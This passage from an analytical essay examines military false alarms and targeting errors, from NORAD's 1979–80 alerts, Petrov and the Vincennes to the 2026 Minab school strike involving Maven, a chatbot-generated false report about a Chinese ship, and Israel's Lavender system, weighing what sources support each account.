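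Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that engineers were testing on NORAD's own computers. Nobody has fully explained how the data reached the live display. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alert, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

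Brown assured Carter that a repeat was impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Yet the U.S. Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes two more cases, apparently in March 1980, in which test data entered the system as real data while a general was supervising. In the first, the data came from a radar station's computer, which the new rule did not cover, and staff recognised the error immediately.

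### A faulty chip, 1980

Early on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. The SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, since parked bombers would have had only minutes to escape. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles approaching, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

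In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the alerts to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200, and NORAD's staff could not see the messages their system was sending.

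Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. If a fault had sent the same plausible numbers to every post, the officers would have had only the first reason to doubt the data.

The response also caused some confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officers mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might raise their own alert, an unnamed defence official would not rule it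 out.

Three days later, engineers looking for the fault ran the system in the same configuration, and the alarm went off again. Some bomber crews started their engines a second time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Brown later told Carter that the suspect chip would not fail again under tests, so this diagnosis is not certain. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

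Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The first judgement fits what happened that night, when nobody took an irreversible step, but it is a weaker guide to what could have happened in worse circumstances. Scott Sagan of Stanford argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was possible. On March 15, 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first as though it might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the false alert would have come on the same day that sensors detected real launches.

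### A Soviet satellite warning, 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. No Soviet inquiry is public, and the account comes largely from interviews Petrov gave years later.

Petrov said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States. He had to decide within minutes and later admitted he had not been sure. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

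Petrov's first reason was sensible, but it would have failed against an attack he did not expect, such as the strike on Soviet leaders and command centres that Moscow feared, which might have begun with only a few missiles. The mood at the time also made the computer's warning easier to believe. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Some senior officials feared a Western attack that autumn. Even so, Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as real.

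### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iran's air force. About seven minutes later, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles at what he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward his ship. The missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

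The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and displays, recorded the flight accurately. Its tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily in its assigned corridor and broadcasting a civilian code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A crew member labeled the airliner an F-14 after he briefly received a military code and matched it to the plane. He had left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, so the code may have come from a fighter on the ground there. Someone then checked the airline schedule in the dark control room and did not find the flight, which was 27 minutes late.

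In the last minute, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, though his console must have shown it climbing. The ship's senior air-defence officer passed this on to Rogers without checking his own console. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure they face an attack unconsciously make new information fit that belief. Jervis had described a similar habit in governments that had weeks to think.

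*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, offers another explanation. The system first labeled the airliner track 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he received was accurate but described the American jet. If this account is correct, the software contributed to the error even though the figures it displayed were accurate.

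Rogers first learned of a possible threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, according to the inquiry report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He had planned to fire at a distance of 20 nautical miles, but held off because no electronic signals had confirmed that the aircraft was a fighter. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

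The captain of the nearby USS Sides saw a gradual climb and no signals from a fighter's radar, and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not tell Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its newer system, had better information.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also doubted that the mistaken F-14 label had changed the outcome, because even without it the crew would have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile. The crew also knew the danger of hesitating. Iraq had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told captains they did not have to wait for an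 enemy to fire first.

Kahn and colleagues present the USS Vincennes's 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The official record does not support the claim that Aegis made that identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew misread or failed to check accurate data about the aircraft's altitude and signals, but Aegis had not identified it as an airliner.

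### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his agency had proposed striking a Yugoslav arms-procurement office and knew its street address but not its location. An officer estimated the location from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, a method unsuitable for aiming bombs, and mistakenly identified the embassy as the office, which was a few hundred metres away.

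The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had moved to the targeted site in 1996, but the databases of sites to avoid still listed its old address, so reviewers who checked the proposed target against them found no conflict. Part of the review only confirmed that the coordinates matched in two records based on the same original estimate. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the intended target, a Yugoslav procurement office, and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but the planners had no reason to ask them because they did not know an embassy was involved.

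China rejected this explanation. The United States later agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. By Fearon's logic, such payments should be more convincing than an apology, yet many people in China still believed the attack was deliberate.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system must identify enemy missiles within seconds, so its software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

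Britain's Ministry of Defence found several causes in its 2004 inquiry. The software's description of anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, making it much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado, whose transponder had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

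On April 2, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the system in 2005 and noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two fatal errors in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, though not every flight passed near a battery. But two of the 11 targets in this count, or 18 percent, were friendly jets.

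### What stopped the errors

| Case | What the machine or database showed | What people believed | Time available | What stopped the error, or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Over 200 missiles, from test data | A possible mass attack, then a false alarm | Minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| NORAD, 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, from a faulty chip | A false alarm, within minutes | Minutes | Silent sensors, illogical numbers and displays that disagreed |
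| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Five missiles | Petrov thought it was probably a false alarm | Minutes | His doubts about a five-missile attack and a new system |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter diving to attack | Less than 4 minutes | Nobody checked the altitude, and the Sides stayed silent |
| Belgrade, 1999 | No embassy at the target's position | The building was an arms office | Weeks | The checks relied on the same outdated records |
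| Patriot, 2003 | A missile where there was a jet | An enemy missile | About a minute for the Tornado | Trust in the software, no identification signal and poor communications |

In the three nuclear alarms, people corrected the machines' errors. On the Vincennes, crew members replaced correct data with false reports. In Belgrade, a person produced the wrong target location, and database checks failed to catch it. The Patriot crew accepted a machine's error. A rule requiring human approval for each strike would have made no difference in the three fatal cases, because humans made the decision at least on the Vincennes, in Belgrade and in the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado.

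Independent sensors did much to keep the 1979 and 1980 false alarms from escalating. The false data had entered between the sensors and the screens, so officers could still check the warnings against the sensors directly. Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes had an independent source in the USS Sides, but its crew's judgement never reached him. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had several databases, but all of them had the same gap.

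More time helps only if people can use it to learn something new. In 1979 officers needed about a minute to notice the mismatch, because the sensor data were already in front of them. In Belgrade, weeks of review did not help. Another minute might have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed. SAC handled this problem better by starting the bombers' engines, which protected the bombers from a real attack and could be reversed if the warning was false. However, an opponent may see the preparations and not know that they are only a precaution.

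### The limits of learning from near misses

These six cases are a selection, partly of errors that became too public to hide. NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that such errors occurred two or three times a year. The public learned of a minor false alert on May 28, 1980 only decades later, when officials declassified a memo to Carter, much of which is still secret. According to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, false events had not stopped by 1985.

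Accounts of even the famous cases disagree on details. Brown counted more than 200 submarine missiles on the screens in 1979, while a later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 missiles and Robert Gates's memoir gives 2,200. Brown gives a time of six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Some of these figures may measure different things, but the differences make any one account a weak basis for a precise argument.

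The record of near misses can show how a system fails, but it gives no reliable error rate and does not show that the system is safe. In the best available count, Hart and Goldwater reported that officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None led to a nuclear launch. If each conference had the same independent chance of ending in a mistaken launch, 147 conferences without one would rule out only chances above about 2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At roughly 98 conferences a year, a 2 percent chance would mean about two mistaken launches a year. A longer record helps, but on the same assumptions even 40 years without a mistaken launch would rule out only risks above about 7 percent a year.

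These cases also come from systems that failed differently from learned models. After 1980, engineers could find and replace the message format that had turned a bad chip into an attack warning, and the British inquiry could recommend a narrower description of an anti-radiation missile. A learned model has no single rule to rewrite, because what it has learned is spread across its internal numbers, and retraining it to fix one error may create others. The faulty chip also produced numbers that looked wrong, whereas a language model's false summary usually reads as smoothly as a true one.

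The human problems are more likely to carry over to AI systems than the protection from separate sensors. A tired crew can ignore an accurate display whether a fixed rule or a learned model produced it. In the 1980 false alarm, the satellites and radars still correctly showed officers that there was no attack. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single fault in the model could make them appear to confirm an attack that isn't happening.

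## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated records seem to have let a wrong target pass review, as they did in Belgrade in 1999, but this time the planners were using an AI system, the Maven Smart System.

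A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself. According to the mission's reconstruction, summarised in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the attack came between 10:30 and 11:30 on a school morning. One missile hit the lower floor, and shortly afterwards a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The attack also hit the naval base next door, and investigators counted seven detonation points across the two sites.

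### How many people died

Early death counts were higher than later ones. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175 deaths on March 11. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 on March 24, citing UN and Iranian officials. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the prosecutor's categories: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. These add up to 156 only if the unborn child is included.

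Drop Site News interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers and also reported at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The match with the prosecutor's count could mean that the count is sound, or that Drop Site used it. Bloomberg reports that slightly more children died, at least 123.

The UN mission's figures also point to 156. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives at least 178 civilian deaths for two strikes, 22 of them at a sports centre in another town, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. But the mission's toll for Minab reportedly comes from Iranian officials, so it is not an independent check, and Gulf News notes that there is no final count. The figure of 156 is the best supported because it comes with a breakdown, but older numbers are still in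 use. A letter from members of Congress to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) on October 8, gave 175.

### A military compound that became a school

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that satellite images show separate walls and entrances, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

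In 2019 an American intelligence analyst logged a note that the site had changed. The analyst's tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later approved the strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. The pictures could therefore have revealed the mistake, and their age would explain less than it seems to. A reviewer who expected a military compound might have taken a marked playground for a parade ground, much as Jervis would predict. Former officers interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school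 strike* (Albergotti, 2026) offer the simpler explanation that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared the pictures with earlier ones.

### MIDB and MARS

The military built the target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the project is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

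At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, according to The Decoder, drawing on earlier Los Angeles Times reporting. Old entries were also a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

A link between the databases would have given the planners access to the 2019 note, but they could easily have overlooked it among thousands of notes attached to thousands of sites. The note would have been much harder to miss if the software had blocked planners from selecting the site until someone resolved the contradiction.

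### From the database to the first day's targets

Albergotti's sources say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance from a list built up over decades. US Central Command (Centcom) maintains the list, and military lawyers review it. If anyone had identified the building as a school, they would have removed it from the list.

The Revolutionary Guard's naval force was high on Centcom's list for the opening attack because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

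Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target after that. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout this process. That confidence would mean more if each reviewer had investigated the site separately. In the launcher example, two checks that used the same database were no better than one. A lawyer who reads "Revolutionary Guard facility" can judge whether the law permits an attack on such a facility without checking whether the building is one.

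The reviewers also had little time. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if 99.9 percent of the target records were correct, an average of one in every 1,000 strikes would hit a wrongly recorded site. At the same error rate, the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days would include an average of 13 such sites.

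Time pressure can explain why nobody caught the error in February 2026, but not why the entry had gone uncorrected for years, because the military was at peace with Iran for most of that time.

Two further checks might have caught the error. The first, target vetting, is an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom did the review. The second uses software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel and find changes. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally request it in the last day or two before a strike if they saw something odd. So the AI tool best suited to finding this error would probably have run only after a person had become suspicious.

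### The civilian-harm team

After an American drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They map where civilians live and gather, estimate who may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that staffing across several teams had fallen by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten to one. The lawmakers also wrote in their letter that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a separate centre required by Congress, had shrunk from more than thirty staff to seven.

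Nobody from the Centcom team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. The inquiry officials blamed cuts to the team and a decision to leave it out of planning, so a larger team might have been left out too.

Such a review might have saved the school. The case that it would have is fairly good, because the team would have started with the civilian surroundings instead of the target record, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. But if ten people had split 1,000 targets and spent an hour on each, every person would have needed 100 hours, more than the planners seem to have had. Even at full strength, the team would have had to choose which sites to examine, and Minab might not have been among them.

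### Competing accounts of the cause

The officials from the internal inquiry say that small failures accumulated. They say some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained where that expectation came from.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias. In most of the experiments, people followed wrong advice, whereas staff here would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The absence of a warning is evidence that the data are current only if the system checks their age. A system that makes no such check would give no warning whether the building was a barracks or a school.

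Albergotti's sources, former military officers and others familiar with parts of the campaign, instead blame human analysts, who they say failed to notice the changes or to enter them in the database. Albergotti argues AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information, and that a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. His article appeared on March 18, less than three weeks after the strike, and relies partly on how the military usually handles such targets.

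Later reporting supports him on the bad record but not on the stronger conclusion that AI played no part. The inquiry officials say planners put the site through Maven and trusted the result too much. The two accounts are reasonably consistent, because people left a false entry in the database and others assumed that software would catch it. The strike might have happened without Maven, since a site listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility would have been an obvious target even for a planner working from a paper list. Maven's speed may have mattered more than its ranking, if it let Centcom approve more targets than its staff could properly check.

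Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often expect more than the contract promises. Maven could therefore have contributed to the strike even if Palantir's claim is true, because the software may have done what the contract required while its users believed it did more.

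The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

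That finding is hard to reconcile with the report that confidence stayed high at every stage. A commander who firmly believes a building is a naval facility does not think she is taking a substantial risk of hitting a school. The mission's view is easier to defend if it refers to the military as an institution. American officials had reason to know that target records could be many years out of date, and one analyst had noticed the changes at this site. Whether that amounts to awareness is partly a legal question and depends on what the commanders knew about the age of their data.

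The Straits Times also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts do not mention this. If it is true, the planners had a second false belief, and the old entry only partly explains the strike. The entry may still have made the intelligence more convincing, because a commander is more likely to visit a base than a primary school.

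The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. In the statements reported by Gulf News, they attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, but did not dispute particular facts about Minab.

### What is documented and what rests on unnamed officials

| Claim | Main public evidence |
|---|---|
| Tomahawk missiles hit the area of the school | A video that the research group Bellingcat matched to the location, and weapons experts' identification |
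| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images |
| US forces carried out the strike | The weapon, the UN inquiry and press reports of a preliminary military finding, but no public admission |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials from the inquiry |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team fell from ten to one | People with direct knowledge, and a lawmakers' letter that repeats it as reported |
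| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials from the inquiry |
| Planners thought a senior commander was there | The UN mission, according to The Straits Times |

The physical facts are well established, but nearly everything known about what happened inside Centcom comes from anonymous sources. They should be taken seriously because they were directly involved in the inquiry. They may also have had reasons to stress some causes over others, such as the staffing cuts or the software.

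The news articles that repeat their account add little evidence. DeCamp and The New Indian Express draw on a Bloomberg investigation whose findings match those in the Los Angeles Times so closely that all three should count as one source. The UN mission worked separately and interviewed 73 people, but its report also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests, so many of those interviews probably had nothing to do with Minab. The mission could use imagery and weapons analysis to determine what the missiles hit, but not what a planner in Florida saw on a screen.

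### The unreleased report

The Pentagon could settle many of the open questions about the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that Reuters reported as early as March 5 that a first internal review had found US forces likely responsible. President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said it might never be possible to say what happened. A full inquiry began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

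By autumn, officials were saying the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing.

The Pentagon did not release its report before the elections. On November 22 the Russian news site 72news.ru, drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by describing the inquiry as unfinished.

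The most useful parts of the report would be the site's full database entry, with the date of each review, and a record of what Maven displayed. These would show whether the software presented an old classification as current, which would call for a change to the display, or showed the date and staff ignored it, which would call for a change in how they review targets.

### An error that needed no enemy

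No public account suggests that Iran or anyone else tampered with the data, and the school operated openly. The decoys, poisoned documents and false signals described earlier all require an opponent to act, but here a record went out of date as the building changed. An accurate vision model would not have helped much, since it could have identified the building correctly without showing what people used it for.

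Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were technically feasible before the strike, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked for them. How many errors the functions miss is not publicly known, and the functions could not have found the 2019 note without access to the system that held it. Some targeting experts have also proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps.

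Checks of this kind could be valuable even if most of their warnings were false. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 54 targets, of which only 8 percent would have outdated records. That is the same share as in the launcher example, but a false alarm there could lead to a strike, whereas one here takes someone an hour to check. Staff could examine 54 targets closely, but they wouldn't have time to do that for all 1,000.

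The software would still miss an average of one outdated record in every two such lists, and staff who trusted it might check less carefully themselves. An opponent who learned of the comparison with public maps could label a barracks as a school on those maps. If Centcom's staff discovered a few such tricks, they might start dismissing warnings about real schools.

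## Other records from recent operations

Outsiders could at least photograph the ruined school in Minab, but the reported case that came closest to a clash between two major powers left no damage to photograph because officials stopped the operation in time.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report was wrong and that an analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18.

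Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's reporting on the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

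The second step, putting the claim into the standard report format, may have mattered more than the first. Officers know that chatbots make mistakes, but they are used to trusting reports in that format. The format hid the fact that the claim came from a chatbot, which was the best reason to doubt it.

The claim was also unlikely because very few ships carry nuclear weapons components. As in the launcher example, a single alarm would probably be false even if the chatbot was usually right. Other intelligence may already have cast suspicion on this ship, but no public account mentions any.

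Officials found the error only when they looked more closely at the report, just before the planned operation. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", but the passages of CNN's text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) refer only to officials. Nobody has explained why they looked. They may have been doing a routine final review of the evidence before a boarding, which would be a working safeguard, though a late one, or the military may have been lucky that one officer had doubts.

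### How solid the account is

CNN's four anonymous sources all described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. The most alarming statements, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from one person. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* attributes them to two different people, which makes them look better supported than they are. The many later articles all depend on CNN, so they do not corroborate its account.

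The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN, so there is no official confirmation or denial. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may matter less because a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

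A more serious gap is that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If it was industrial equipment that a weapons programme could also use, the chatbot presented a real possibility as a certainty. If it was furniture, the chatbot invented the danger. Many articles call the error a hallucination, which fits the second case better than the first. In both cases, the fault seems to lie in the model's false conclusion and in its users' failure to catch the mistake before the report went out. The manifest and the intercepts may have been accurate.

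Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the episode in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. They wrote that it "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The letter gives their judgement of the danger but no new evidence. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, which quotes the letter, describes the case as a misidentified ship. The error was about the cargo, and no account suggests that anyone confused the ship with another or had its position wrong.

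The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued on its voyage, and it calls the actual result a misuse of resources. It says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

A case from 1993 partly supports the calmer view. The United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was angry, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. The case also shows that intelligence agencies can misjudge a cargo without AI. However, China had agreed to that inspection. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous, and China would have had little reason to believe that a chatbot was to blame.

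A war could have started only if the boarding had gone ahead, someone had resisted or retaliated, and at least one government had responded with more force. None of that happened. But officers began preparing to use force because of a false belief that AI had helped create, and no other public case between major powers comes as close to this kind of miscalculation.

One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials also said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If, hypothetically, one prompt in a million led to a false claim in a formal report, 10 million prompts would lead to ten such claims.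 Most prompts probably have nothing to do with intelligence, but even a rare error could recur at this scale.

### Gospel and Lavender

In the ship case, one analyst relied on a chatbot for one conclusion. Israel reportedly used AI to produce a very large number of targets in Gaza. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

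Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. They told him that the software learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

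The reported error rate of about 10 percent comes from a check early in the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged about 90 percent of the labels correct. The army then approved wide use of Lavender. If the error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. If the sample had 300 people, the estimate would range from about 2,400 to 5,000.

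That range accounts only for sampling error. The staff checked the labels against the army's own intelligence and definition of a militant, so mistakes in either would not count as errors. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives". A model trained on such labels could flag these workers and still do well in a test that used the same definition.

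According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Because Hamas's armed wing has no women, this check would catch a woman wrongly marked as a militant, but it would miss a civilian man whose phone records resembled a militant's.

In an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about how officers used the output, since a database could also hold scores that officers treated as decisions. But the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, also reported by The Guardian, in which an Israeli colonel described using machine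 learning to find new Hamas targets in 2021. The lecture does not confirm the reported 10 percent error rate or the 20-second reviews.

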